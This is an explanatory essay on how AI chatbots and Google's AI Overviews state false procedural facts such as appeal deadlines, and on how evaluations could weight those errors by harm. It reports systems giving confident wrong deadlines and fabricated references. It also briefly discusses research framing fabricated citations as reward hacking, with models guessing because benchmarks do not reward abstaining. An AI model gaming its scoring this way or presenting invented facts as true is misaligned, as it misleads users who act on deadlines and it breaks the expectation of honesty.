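# False Deadlines from AI Systems: The Harm of Invented Procedural Facts and How Evaluations Could Count It

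## What can go wrong when someone asks a chatbot for a deadline

People ask AI systems how long they have to appeal a ruling, which form an office wants, or whether their income falls under a limit. These are questions about procedural facts, meaning what a rule-governed process requires, such as a deadline, a threshold, a step, a form, or the office to contact. AI systems sometimes get these facts wrong, in sentences that read like correct ones. Most tests of AI accuracy count a wrong deadline as one error, the same as a wrong birthday. One argument against counting them equally is that a deadline is actionable, meaning it tells readers what to do and by when. Believing a wrong deadline changes what readers do, and they may lose something as a result.

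Google's AI Overviews, the AI-generated summaries that often appear above its search results, have given the wrong deadline for appealing an arbitration order in California. In *¡Ay, yai, AI! Another horror story*, a June 2026 column for the legal newspaper the Daily Journal, the appellate lawyer Benjamin Shatz (2026) gives three ways of asking Google for the deadline, from a short search phrase to a question that specifies an order denying arbitration. The phrasing of the summaries varied, often even for identical queries, but all three that he quotes gave 20 days, when the usual period is 60.

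Arbitration is a private substitute for a court case. If one side sues in court despite an arbitration agreement, the other can petition the judge to compel arbitration, and if the judge refuses, the losing side can appeal without waiting for the case to end. In the California Supreme Court's decision in *Meinhardt v. City of Sunnyvale*, Justice Jenkins (2024) cites the statute that makes such a refusal appealable. Under *Rule 8.104. Time to appeal*, in the California Rules of Court, a party must file within 60 days after the court clerk or another party serves notice that the court has entered its judgment, or within 180 days of entry if nobody serves notice. A later subdivision extends "judgment" to cover appealable orders, so these limits also apply to an order denying arbitration. The Judicial Council of California's *Information on Appeal Procedures for Unlimited Civil Cases* (2025),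 a leaflet for the public, gives the same limits.

The same rules do set a 20-day deadline for one group of cases. In 2016 California passed a law to speed up appeals over arbitration in these cases. The Judicial Council of California described them as claims under the state's act protecting elderly and dependent adults in which the court has also granted a party preference, meaning an early trial date. The Council's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2017) then set the time to appeal at 20 days. Marc Poster, explaining the change to business trial lawyers, warned of "traps for the unwary". The advisory comment on rule 8.104 lists this period among the "very limited exceptions" to the standard time.

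The longest of the three summaries follows the wording of the exception almost phrase by phrase, including the "file-endorsed copy" of the order. So the system probably picked up the special rule and dropped the condition attached to it. This is an inference, but it explains the wording better than the possibility that the system invented the number. Two of the summaries also used the word "typically", although the 20-day period is not typical.

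On that reading, the answer is incomplete because it gives a real rule but leaves out a necessary part of it. An invented answer would give a rule that never existed, and an outdated answer would give one that was once in force. A company appealing in an ordinary contract dispute gets a false deadline in all three cases, but the faults have different causes and probably different remedies.

The harm also depends on whether the stated deadline is too short or too long. Suppose a chatbot says "20 days" when the deadline is 60. Someone who reads this in the first week will hurry, perhaps pay for rushed legal work, and file in time. Someone who first looks on day 30 may conclude that it is too late and drop an appeal that could still be filed for another month. The reverse mistake could lead a nursing home in an elder abuse case to file on day 50, and the court would have to dismiss the appeal.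 Jenkins quotes earlier decisions calling for bright-line rules in this area for much the same reason. When the limit is unclear, some parties forfeit appeals by accident and others file needless ones out of fear.

### How a language model produces an answer

AI Overviews and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models. Here, "chatbot" covers both, as well as AI Mode, a conversational version of Google's search that Common Sense Media (2026) describes as "chatbot-like". As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains, a model first learns by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. It learns how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. To produce an answer, the system picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats. After this initial training, developers train the model further so that its output is more useful and contains fewer errors.

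When a chatbot's answer begins "You have", a number of days is a natural continuation, and 20, 30 and 60 all make good English. The chatbot will probably give the right figure if its training text contains that figure many times in the right context. Otherwise it may still give a number, because nothing in the basic procedure for generating text looks up the rule.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for one author's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

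Such an output is usually called a hallucination, but definitions vary. OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai at MIT, defines them as false information that a language model outputs. Kalai and colleagues mention a common alternative, which is output with no grounding in the training data or the prompt. The choice of definition matters for the California answer, which is plausible and false but seems to rest on a real rule, so a strict reader of the alternative definition might not count it. For someone facing a deadline, the more useful definition is the broader one, in which a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact.

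An answer's tone is a poor guide to whether it is correct. In the experiments in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but the error rate for unhedged answers is still too high for readers to trust an answer just because it sounds confident. Some questions in the experiments left out something the answer depended on. The models attempted 471 answers to these, and only 27 stated an assumption or pointed out the gap. Shatz's three queries have such gaps. The shortest does not specify whether the judge granted or denied arbitration, and none mentions what the lawsuit is about, which determines whether the deadline is 20 days or 60.

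Retrieval is the main technical remedy for missing knowledge. When a user asks a question, the system looks up documents and gives them to the model to answer from. This lets the model use a rule that changed after its training ended and lets the reader follow a link to the source. Google's AI Overviews work this way. Their sources range "from trustworthy sites to Facebook posts", according to a New York Times passage reproduced in beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?*

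An AI system can give a wrong answer even when it has found the right page. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026) describes a Toronto data analyst who asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The overview's answer, that there were no credible reports of his death, appeared directly above a link to a newspaper article about it.

### How a benchmark turns answers into an error rate

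Researchers measure how often a model is wrong by using a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers and a rule for grading. SimpleQA, a widely used benchmark, has 4,326 short factual questions. One asks in which years the nineteenth-century Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president.

Each response is correct, wrong, or an abstention, where the model declines to answer. For a procedural question, sending the user to the responsible office instead also counts as abstaining. OpenAI published the following SimpleQA results for two of its 2025 models. The models are old now, but their results show the arithmetic well.

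| Response | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

The error rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions, which gives 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 75% for o4-mini. Their accuracy is almost the same, but o4-mini answered far more often when it didn't have the right answer. If only attempted answers count, the error rates rise to 54% (26 of 48) for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 76% (75 of 99) for o4-mini.

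The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the startup Oumi used the same questions to test Google's summaries for the New York Times, running 4,326 searches from SimpleQA. AI Overviews were correct 85% of the time in October and 91% in February, after Google had moved to a newer model. In February, about 390 searches (9%) still didn't produce a correct answer.

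An error rate like SimpleQA's gives every wrong answer the same weight. A wrong year in an answer about Santa Anna raises the rate by 1/4,326, or about 0.02 percentage points. If SimpleQA included a question about appealing an arbitration order, a wrong deadline would raise the rate by the same amount.

### The argument against counting all errors equally

The case for treating false deadlines differently has four premises and a conclusion.

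1. Models state false procedural facts often enough to matter.
2. People act on them without checking.
3. The resulting loss is often large and hard to undo.
4. Invented opinions are less likely to cause such a loss.

Conclusion: an evaluation that counts all errors equally misstates the harm.

A little notation shows how the pieces fit together. For any kind of false statement $k$, the average harm per answer is roughly

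$$h_k = e_k \times a_k \times c_k$$

where $e_k$ is the share of answers containing a false statement of that kind, $a_k$ is the chance that a reader who receives one acts on it without checking, and $c_k$ is the average loss when that happens. Premises 1, 2 and 3 concern these three quantities for procedural facts. Premise 4 makes the comparison: for invented opinions, $a_k \times c_k$ is smaller. An ordinary error rate captures only $e_k$.

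Two models with the same error rate can cause very different losses. In a made-up example, each model makes 5 errors in 100 answers, but one model's errors are all false deadlines and the other's are all invented opinions. Readers act on half of the false deadlines without checking and lose $1,000 each time, but they act on only a tenth of the invented opinions and lose $100 each time. The expected loss per 100 answers is $2,500 for the first model and $50 for the second.

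The example also shows how much the argument depends on premise 4. Even if premises 1 to 3 are true and false deadlines do serious damage, counting all errors equally is wrong only if some errors do more damage than others. If every model produced the two kinds of error in the same proportion, an equal count would still rank the models correctly, though it would give a poor idea of how much harm each one did. The conclusion therefore matters most to someone choosing between models when the mix of errors differs from one model to the next.

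*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) notes that the harm an error does depends on its context, and that a made-up expansion of an acronym is less harmful than a hallucination about how much weight an elevator can carry. Whether invented deadlines are also among the more harmful errors is an empirical question, and each premise behind that claim needs its own kind of evidence.

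For premise 1, that means an error rate measured on procedural questions. Shatz's three queries show that a popular product can give a false deadline, but not how often. The Oumi figures give a rate, but for questions of the Santa Anna type. Slashdot's *Testing Suggests Google's AI Overviews Tells Millions of Lies Per Hour* (2026) quotes Google spokesperson Ned Adriance, who objected to the figures on similar grounds, saying the test "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". A good test would start from questions people really ask, including badly phrased ones, and grade the answers against the rules in force at the relevant place and date. It would run each question several times, since the answers vary, and record the type of error, because a count of invented rules alone would miss the California answer.

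Premise 2 is about behaviour, so surveys of how far people trust AI can only partly test it. A fuller test would observe people who have received an answer, in some cases a false one, and record what they do next. The main thing to record is whether they verify the answer, meaning that they check it against an independent source before acting on it, for example by opening the court's own page or ringing the office. Clicking a link that merely repeats the claim would not count. The stakes also have to be realistic, because somebody who never checks a trivia answer might well check the last day for an appeal.

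The evidence for premise 3 lies partly in the rules. A rule may allow an extension, a late filing for good cause, or neither. Under *Rule 8.104. Time to appeal*, for example, a court may not extend the time to appeal except in the circumstances of one other rule. But a handful of disasters would not justify the word "often" in the premise. That requires a sample of procedural errors that includes harmless ones, such as a deadline that was a few days too early or a form that a clerk swapped at the counter, with some record of who could repair the damage and how much that would cost.

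Premise 4 is probably the hardest to test, and it needs a direct comparison between false deadlines and invented opinions. A chatbot might say, without basis, that an appeal is hardly worth the money. A reader who believes this could miss the real deadline on day 60, just like one who believes that time ran out on day 20. A fair test would give comparable readers the same decision, show some a false deadline and others a baseless opinion, and track what both groups did and what they lost as a result.

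## What a procedural fact is and how it differs from an opinion

Comparing false deadlines with invented opinions requires telling them apart, which is often easy. "You have 60 days to appeal" is a claim about a rule, and "an appeal would be a waste of money" is a judgement. But "you probably don't qualify" combines the two, so graders need definitions to classify it.

### Five kinds of procedural fact

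A procedural fact states what the rules of an authority, such as a legislature or an agency, require in a process such as a court appeal, a benefit claim or an election. A false one has the same form but doesn't match the rules.

The main kinds of procedural fact are deadlines, thresholds, steps, documents and contacts. A 1976 American law on mining claims, which are rights to mine on federal land, has examples of nearly all of them. According to a Justice Department brief, the steps for holders of existing claims were to record the claim once and then file again every year. The deadline for the yearly filing was "prior to December 31". It required any one of three documents: a notice that the holder intended to keep the claim, an affidavit about work done on it, or a detailed reporting form. Holders had to file with two contacts, state officials and the federal Bureau of Land Management.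 A threshold is a number that determines whether a rule applies to somebody, such as the minimum age of 18 for voting in Minnesota.

"The office usually replies within six weeks" is not a procedural fact, because it describes how fast the staff work, not what applicants must do. "Take one tablet twice a day" is an instruction, but it is not a procedural fact either, because whether it is right depends on biology, and no authority could change that by issuing a new rule.

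### Why common sense cannot recover a deadline

In *The Construction of Social Reality*, the philosopher John Searle (1995) separates brute facts, which need no human institutions, from institutional facts, which depend on them. The presence of snow near the summit of Mount Everest is a brute fact. A piece of paper is a five-dollar bill only because people have the institution of money, so a chemist could not discover its value by analysing it.

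Searle's formula for the rules behind such facts is "X counts as Y in context C". One of his examples, in *Human Social Reality and Language*, is that a certain knight's move counts as putting the opposing king in check. Similarly, handing a certain document to a California court within the usual 60 days counts as appealing in time. The rule is the only reason that handing it over on day 61 does not.

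Searle also explains how such a rule comes to hold. Some utterances, which he calls declarations, make something true by declaring it. Someone chairing a meeting can adjourn it by saying that it is adjourned, and an authority can create a 60-day limit in the same way. Assertions, by contrast, are supposed to match a reality that already exists. A chatbot's output "you have 60 days" is an assertion, so it is correct only if it matches the limit the authority set.

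Facts made by people are still facts, not opinions. That a piece of paper is a twenty-dollar bill depends on collective acceptance, but, as Searle (2006) writes in *Social Ontology*, "If I believe the contrary, I am simply mistaken." He contrasts "Rembrandt was born in 1606", which is true or false whatever anyone feels about it, with "Rembrandt was a better painter than Rubens", which is a matter of opinion. Like the birth date, a deadline doesn't depend on what the speaker or the reader thinks of it, although it does depend on what an authority decided and on people accepting that authority.

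Common sense is little help with procedural facts. Anyone can test whether ice floats by dropping some into a glass of water, but checking an appeal deadline means consulting the authority that set it, or a record of what it decided, because nothing outside the law favours 60 days over 50. Common sense can rule out a deadline of four minutes, and anyone who has dealt with courts will find 30 or 60 days more likely than 47, but that familiarity also makes a false deadline of 30 days more convincing.

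The mining law shows how a sensible guess can fail. It required yearly papers to be filed "prior to December 31", but the owners of several claims filed theirs on 31 December 1980, the natural guess for a yearly deadline. In *United States v. Locke* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the papers were due by 30 December and that the late filing was enough to lose the claim. A lower court had thought that one day late was close enough. Even the Bureau of Land Management had got the date wrong. A justice who wrote separately pointed out that the Bureau's 1978 pamphlet gave the date as "on or before December 31", and that the owners had relied on advice from its local office. The Bureau later began sending yearly reminders with the right date.

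### What counts as an invented opinion

An opinion is invented when no facts about the case support it and no person holds it. The phrase "invented opinion" can cover several quite different outputs.

An AI system can make up a judgement, such as "an appeal isn't worth the money", when it has no information about the sum at stake or the lawyer's fee. It can attribute a view to somebody who never expressed it, for example by making up a quotation from a judge. It can also present a prediction as an assessment. "Your case is weak" sounds like the result of an examination, but it may be only a guess about what a court will do.

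False attributions are not really opinions in Searle's sense, because whether a judge wrote a certain sentence is a matter of record, like Rembrandt's birth date. Predictions are harder to classify. One wrong prediction proves little, but courts eventually decide the cases, so researchers could check a few hundred predictions against the outcomes. The made-up judgement is closest to Searle's example of an opinion, a comparison of Rembrandt with Rubens, though even then somebody could check whether it makes sense given typical legal fees.

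So the result of any comparison with false deadlines will depend on which of these outputs a researcher picks. An experiment that used fake quotations as its "opinions" would be comparing two kinds of factual error.

### What makes a statement actionable

An actionable statement tells readers what to do and by when. The Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT), from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), rates leaflets and videos for patients on a similar quality. AHRQ's *What Is the PEMAT?* defines materials as actionable when people of varying backgrounds and health literacy "can identify what they can do based on the information presented".

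For printed material, raters answer seven questions about actionability. To pass AHRQ's *Item 20*, the material must clearly identify at least one action. "Make sure your children wear helmets every time they ride a bike" passes, but "Ninety-one percent of bicyclists killed in 2009 weren't wearing helmets" fails. A later item requires explicit steps. "Eat less salt" fails it, but a limit of one teaspoon a day with advice on reading food labels passes. On the AHRQ scoring form, each pass earns one point and the score is the percentage of possible points, so a leaflet that passes five items out of seven gets 71%.

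The helmet statistic is important, specific and checkable, but not actionable. Other statements can combine these properties differently. The ratings below are for a reader who has just lost a ruling in court.

| Statement | Important | Specific | Checkable | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The years in which Santa Anna was vice president of Mexico | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Most appeals fail" | Yes | No | Yes | Not by itself |
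| "Staple the form in the top left corner" | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "It is too late for you to appeal" | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| "You should settle" | Yes | No | Only in part | Yes |

AHRQ warns that PEMAT does not assess accuracy, so a leaflet with a false deadline can score as well as one with the true deadline. Its idea of actionability is still useful here, because what a statement would lead someone to do is separate from whether it is true. A more serious problem is that the scale looks for an action the reader can take. "It is too late for you to appeal" identifies none, so it would fail item 20, even though it could stop the reader from appealing. The definition of actionable therefore also has to cover statements about *whether* to act.

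Sehat, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Misinformation as a Harm*, interviewed 23 fact-checkers and developed a questionnaire for deciding which false claims to tackle first. One of its five dimensions is a related notion, actionability, which they define so that misinformation is more harmful the more it spurs direct action. The questions cover, for instance, whether a message contains an explicit call to action, or dates and times for coordinating one. They emphasise physical harm, so they suit a call for violence better than a wrong filing date, and they too concern getting people to act rather than getting them to give up. The framework supports giving priority to actionable falsehoods, but that support comes from expert judgement and earlier classifications of harm. Sehat and colleagues did not measure how much damage such claims do.

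Whether a statement is actionable also depends on the reader. An appeal deadline is actionable for somebody who lost a ruling last week, but usually not for a student revising for an exam. A grader therefore has to imagine a reader with the problem the question describes. Opinions can be actionable too, such as "you should settle."

### Dates that are too late and dates that are too early

If a chatbot gives a deadline later than the true one, the people at risk are those who file after the true deadline but no later than the chatbot's. In the mining case this gap was a single day, and the owners filed on that day.

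If $s$ is earlier than $d$, the people at risk are those who first look after $s$ has passed but before $d$, like the reader on day 30 in the California example. Whether $s$ is earlier or later than $d$, a wider gap puts more people at risk, and people who act well before both dates suffer little harm.

Complaints and court records probably undercount dates that are too early, because a person who gives up after such a date has passed files nothing and may never find out that there was still time. A person who files late after being given a date that is too late gets a rejection, and perhaps a court judgment with their name on it.

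Errors in thresholds, steps and documents, like errors in deadlines, can overstate or understate what a process requires. An answer overstates the requirement if it gives a deadline that is too early, and understates it if the deadline is too late. An answer that gives too low an income limit for a benefit discourages people who would have qualified. Minnesota does not require voters to show identification, so telling a voter there that she needs a photo ID could keep her at home. In a state that does require one, telling a voter she doesn't need it could get her turned away at the polling place. A wrong contact neither overstates nor understates a requirement, but the time somebody loses at the wrong office can make them miss a deadline.

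### Hard cases

A correct deadline can mislead if a condition is missing. A reader who knows only that she has 60 days for a California appeal may count from the day she opened the envelope instead of the day the notice was served, and file too late. Google's 20-day answer didn't say which cases the limit covers. A grader should ask what the answer would lead this reader to believe about her own case. If the missing part changes what she has to do, the answer gives her a false procedural fact, even if a lawyer could interpret it as true.

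Outdated rules are easier to classify. After *Locke*, Congress passed another law on mining claims, which set a fee of $100 per claim and gave small miners until 31 August to certify that they qualified for a waiver. The D.C. Circuit (2003), a federal appeals court, upheld both that deadline and the forfeiture of claims whose owner had not paid the fee. A small miner who relied on the date in *Locke* would have filed the certificate about four months late. A deadline, unlike a physical constant, can change overnight, so an answer that was right ten years ago counts as false if the rule has since changed.

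"You probably do not qualify" usually depends on a threshold, such as an income limit, even though it sounds like an opinion. The reader can't tell whether "probably" reflects uncertainty about their income or about the limit. If the system used an invented limit, the answer depends on a false procedural fact that never appears in the text. If an official has discretion over the decision, the sentence is closer to a prediction. A grader can treat the answer as a claim about the rule, hedged or not, if the rule and the details the user gave are enough to determine whether the user qualifies.

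A rule of thumb can also become a false limit when it is presented as the authority's deadline. "Get your papers in by the middle of December" would have been good advice for the owners in *Locke*. "The deadline is the middle of December" would have been false, and an owner who read it on 20 December might have given up with ten days left to file.

Sometimes the rule itself is in dispute. In *The Ontology of Social Reality*, an exchange with Searle, the philosopher Barry Smith objects that Searle's formula "X counts as Y in context C" works badly for contested property rights, where people disagree about which context applies. Searle replies that some of these problems are for law or politics to settle, not philosophical analysis. The same seems true of procedural facts. When two legal texts appear to conflict and no court has decided between them, a chatbot can't settle the question by choosing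 one. A good answer would give the rule officials currently apply and mention the dispute.

### A similar line in election law

The U.S. Supreme Court has distinguished between misleading people about a procedure and expressing a political view. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), it struck down Minnesota's ban on political badges, buttons and clothing in polling places. Officials had applied the ban to buttons with the words "Please I. D. Me", which the state argued were designed to confuse voters about whether they needed photo identification. In a footnote, Chief Justice Roberts accepted that a state may prohibit "messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures".

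The Court struck down the ban because Minnesota had no workable definition of "political" clothing. It agreed that a state may keep some campaigning out of the polling place, but the state must draw a reasonable line between what it allows and what it forbids. Political opinion therefore kept some protection even there, while the footnote treated deliberate deception about how to vote as something a state could forbid. The decision did not depend on the footnote, however.

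In August 2026 a federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, read it narrowly in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*. The case concerned a Minnesota law that, in the 60 days before an election, bans spreading information about voting if the speaker knows it is materially false and intends to stop somebody from voting. A state statute allows felons who have left prison but are still serving their sentences to vote, but the Alliance argues that the state constitution forbids it. Minnesota argued that claims about who *should be* able to vote are constitutionally protected but false claims about who *is* eligible are not, a distinction much like the one between opinions and procedural facts.

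Judge Stras rejected it. Each side had a legal text to support its view, and he quoted a Supreme Court decision on how "expressions of 'opinion' may often imply an assertion of objective fact". The court ordered a preliminary injunction for the Alliance and its members. A false polling date would be much easier to classify than this dispute over eligibility. But the court also held, more broadly, that false statements about voting are not a traditional category of unprotected speech.

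Part of that reasoning is relevant to actionable errors. Stras contrasted the Minnesota law with fraud laws, which require that somebody acted on the false statement and suffered for it. In the Eighth Circuit's view, this reliance creates the harm that leaves fraud unprotected, and the Minnesota law did not require it. The court also objected that the law banned telling eligible people that they could not vote, but did not ban telling 16-year-olds that they could.

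The parallel with chatbots does not extend to intent. The *Mansky* footnote is about messages "intended to mislead", and the Minnesota law applied only to speakers who knew that what they said was false. When a chatbot gives a wrong date, usually nobody meant to deceive the reader. Intent matters to a court because it is deciding whether the state may punish a speaker, but an evaluation of harm concerns the reader, who can miss a deadline as easily because of an honest mistake as because of a lie. In *Locke*, the agency that kept the records advised the owners, apparently in good faith, and they still filed their papers a day late.

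## Why models invent dates, numbers and citations, and how often

A language model can't work out a deadline from common sense, so it can give one reliably only if the deadline was in its training text or is in a document the system has looked up. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved a version of this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, with a theorem that sets a minimum error rate for certain models. Kalai and colleagues later extended the theorem to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

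### Facts that follow no pattern

The theorem covers arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. One of Kalai and Vempala's examples is what a certain person had for lunch last Tuesday. By contrast, a model can tell that 17 is less than 252,395 without having seen the two numbers together, because it can learn the rule from other comparisons. A filing deadline that a local office chose for itself is closer to an arbitrary fact, because knowing the deadlines of a thousand other offices helps very little in working it out.

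Suppose the training text includes millions of statements, each giving one office's deadline for one procedure. Some deadlines appear many times and others never. The developer can't list the missing deadlines but can estimate how often they will come up, using a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and that goes back to Alan Turing. The method treats a statement removed at random from the text as if it were new. If its deadline appeared only once, the remaining text no longer contains it. So if a quarter of the statements give a deadline that appears nowhere else, about a quarter of new statements will give one that the model has never seen.

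A model can only guess at a deadline it has never seen. If 100 different numbers of days are equally likely, its guess will be wrong 99 times out of 100. If people ask about each deadline as often as the training text mentions it, a model that always answers will give a wrong answer about a quarter of the time.

A model may perfectly reproduce deadlines that appear only once in its training data. The number of such deadlines matters because it can be used to estimate how many others are missing from the data, and the errors come from the missing ones.

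A model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but its initial training discourages that because it teaches the model to imitate text, and text about deadlines usually gives a number. Kalai and colleagues measure one aspect of this imitation, called calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. For a language model, Kalai and colleagues consider all the answers to which it gives a probability above some threshold, and compare how often the model produces them with how often they occur in the kind of text it learned from. The difference, $\delta$, is the miscalibration. Initial training tends to make $\delta$ small, because if the two frequencies differ, raising or lowering all those probabilities together would improve the model's predictions.

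### A floor for local deadlines

Kalai and colleagues prove their result for an idealised set of questions. Each question has one correct answer, which chance picks from a list of equally likely ones, independently of the other questions. Every training statement either gives the correct answer or says "I don't know". Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

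Here err is the share of the model's responses that are wrong, and $N$ is the number of training statements. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training text, divided by $N$. The number of possible wrong answers to question $c$ is $|E_c|$, and the formula uses its smallest value across all questions.

For a made-up example, take a large country whose local offices set deadlines for permits, licences and appeals, each a random whole number of days from 1 to 100. The training text contains 4 million statements of these deadlines, and 1 million of them give a deadline that appears nowhere else. For a perfectly calibrated model, with $\delta = 0$, the floor is

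$$0.25 - \frac{2}{99} - \frac{35 + 6\ln 4{,}000{,}000}{2{,}000} \approx 0.25 - 0.020 - 0.063 = 0.167$$

So at least one answer in six is wrong, even though the training text contained no false deadline. The theorem also implies that some calibrated model can keep its error rate below 25.4% in this example. The rough estimate of a quarter falls between these two bounds.

The floor is informative only for very large collections of facts. With 10,000 statements instead of 4 million, the sample-size term alone would be 90 percentage points, which is more than the singleton rate, so the theorem would not guarantee any minimum. Turing's estimate would still be a fair guide to how much was missing.

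Kalai and Vempala's original bound suits deadlines even less well. Its simplest form subtracts 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones. That hardly matters for invented book titles, because plausible titles vastly outnumber real books. A deadline between 1 and 100 days has only 99 false versions for each true one, so the subtraction comes to about 3, or 300 percentage points. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, points out that under a weaker set of assumptions the original bound also becomes uninformative once the training text is too large relative to the number of possible statements missing from it.

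### When the floor disappears

Real deadlines cluster at round figures such as 14, 30 and 60 days, and many offices take theirs from a state or national law. If half of the unseen deadlines in the example were 30 days, a model that always guessed 30 would be wrong about 12% of the time instead of 25%. Kalai and Vempala similarly remark that if many people eat predictable lunches, a model can learn the pattern and may hallucinate less.

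Abstention removes the floor completely. Suppose a model gives every deadline it has seen and otherwise says "I don't know". It makes no errors, but it abstains on a quarter of the questions, where the training text would have given a number. That makes $\delta$ about 25 percentage points, which cancels the singleton rate, so the example is consistent with the theorem. For this reason Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable. They note that anyone could combine a question-and-answer database with a calculator to build a system that never hallucinates, as long as it says "I don't know" to everything else.

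Experiments support this part of the theory. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns deliberately made models less calibrated by concentrating probability on facts that the models had learned well, and the models hallucinated less. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tested a simpler measure. Telling models that they may abstain lowered the share of fabricated citations for every type of question, including questions with no correct citation. Many models still guess, partly because most tests score both a wrong answer and "I don't know" as zero.

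Retrieval removes a different assumption, that the answer has to come from the training text. If the system finds the office's current notice, the model can take the deadline from it, however rarely that deadline appeared in training. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for a model to misstate a document it has been given, since a checker could compare the answer with the document. If the search finds nothing useful, the model still has to guess or abstain.

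### Old rules and rules from elsewhere

A model can also get a deadline wrong because the wrong number is common in its training text. When a legislature cuts an appeal period from 60 days to 30, years of court opinions, guides and forum posts still give the old figure, and at first only a few texts give the new one. A model that imitates its training text may well repeat the old figure. The theorem assumes that the training text is true and the world doesn't change, so these errors add to the minimum error rate it establishes.

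A question that names no place, such as "How long do I have to appeal?", has many correct answers, and a model may give the one for whichever state appears most in its training text. Kalai and colleagues don't count such cases as errors, because they judge an answer by the prompt and the response alone. Their example is a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles.

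Asking again in different words can help distinguish these faults from invention. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, separate errors that change with the prompt from errors that persist. They gave 16 models, many of them small and several years old, the same multiple-choice questions in different formats. On a medical benchmark, more than half of the questions got different answers depending on the format, though overall accuracy hardly changed. On a benchmark of common misconceptions, the models tended to repeat the same wrong answer.

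If the deadline changes when the question is rephrased, it is probably a guess. A deadline that stays the same may be correct, but it may also be an old rule or a rule from another state, so repeating the question doesn't verify the answer. Google's 20-day answer for California stayed the same, which is another sign that the number came from a real exception.

### Errors in counting the days

A model that knows the right rule must still calculate the date. Arithmetic follows fixed rules, so the argument about unseen facts doesn't apply, but Kalai and colleagues show that models can fail at simple counting for another reason. They asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3. The model processes text in chunks of several letters, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by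 letter and got the correct answer, 1.

Calculating a legal deadline takes several such steps. *Closing the Loop* (2026) uses the German rules as an example of a calculation that a program could do exactly. The program adds the statutory period to the starting date, uses the last day of the month if the month is too short, and moves a deadline that falls on a weekend or public holiday to the next working day. If somebody receives a notice on Saturday 30 January 2027 and has one month to respond, the period ends on 28 February, because there is no 30 February. That is a Sunday, so the deadline moves to Monday 1 March.

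Treating a month as 30 days gives 1 March as well, but only by luck. For a notice that arrives on 1 February 2027, the correct deadline is again 1 March, but the shortcut gives 3 March, so anyone who relied on it could file two days late.

*Time as Structure* (2026) tested four models on deadlines from tribunal cases. One model reached the right date only because two errors cancelled out. The smaller models chose the wrong starting date, overlooked a convention that takes a day off the period, or missed conditions about conciliation, the attempt to settle a dispute before a hearing. Some made up the date of a missing certificate. The strongest model got most of the arithmetic right but could still give a deadline or verdict that contradicted its own working. In a case about conduct that continued over time, all four models, regardless of size, differed from the tribunal by 206 days because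 they interpreted the law differently.

Other tests cover parts of the problem. In *SOP-Maze* (2025), a test of following business procedures, models made significant errors calculating how long a customer service agent had taken to reply, even when the conversation gave exact timestamps. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tested seven models on calendars and time zones, partly with 500 questions that language models had written and people had checked. The models performed differently on these more natural questions than on questions generated from templates, which weakens any claim that they handle calendars robustly. The benchmark leaves out holidays that vary by region, which the German calculation needs. *LexKairos* (2026) is closer to what courts do. It includes tasks on whether a right has expired and whether the time for bringing a lawsuit has run out.

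These tests don't give a general error rate for deadlines, because they use different kinds of questions and *Time as Structure* covers only a small set of cases. They suggest that stronger models make fewer arithmetic mistakes, and that a correct date is weak evidence that the model worked it out correctly.

Researchers usually test how well a model recalls dates by asking short factual questions. Many SimpleQA answers are dates or numbers, but overall scores, such as the 91% for Google's AI Overviews, don't show how many of the errors were wrong dates. Tests of references are more specific because each reference contains a year that researchers can check.

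### How often models invent references

Researchers began studying invented references soon after ChatGPT's release. In 2023, Walters and Wilder examined references from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 42 topics. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were to works that didn't exist, as reported in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). The fabricated references always named a real journal. Among references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had substantive errors, such as a wrong volume or page number.

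The most informative recent test is by Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models without web search to supply it. They searched four indexes for every title the models produced and reviewed possible matches by hand. They counted a reference as fabricated if no indexed paper matched its title, and as verifiable if the paper was real and at least one of the reference's identifying numbers led to it.

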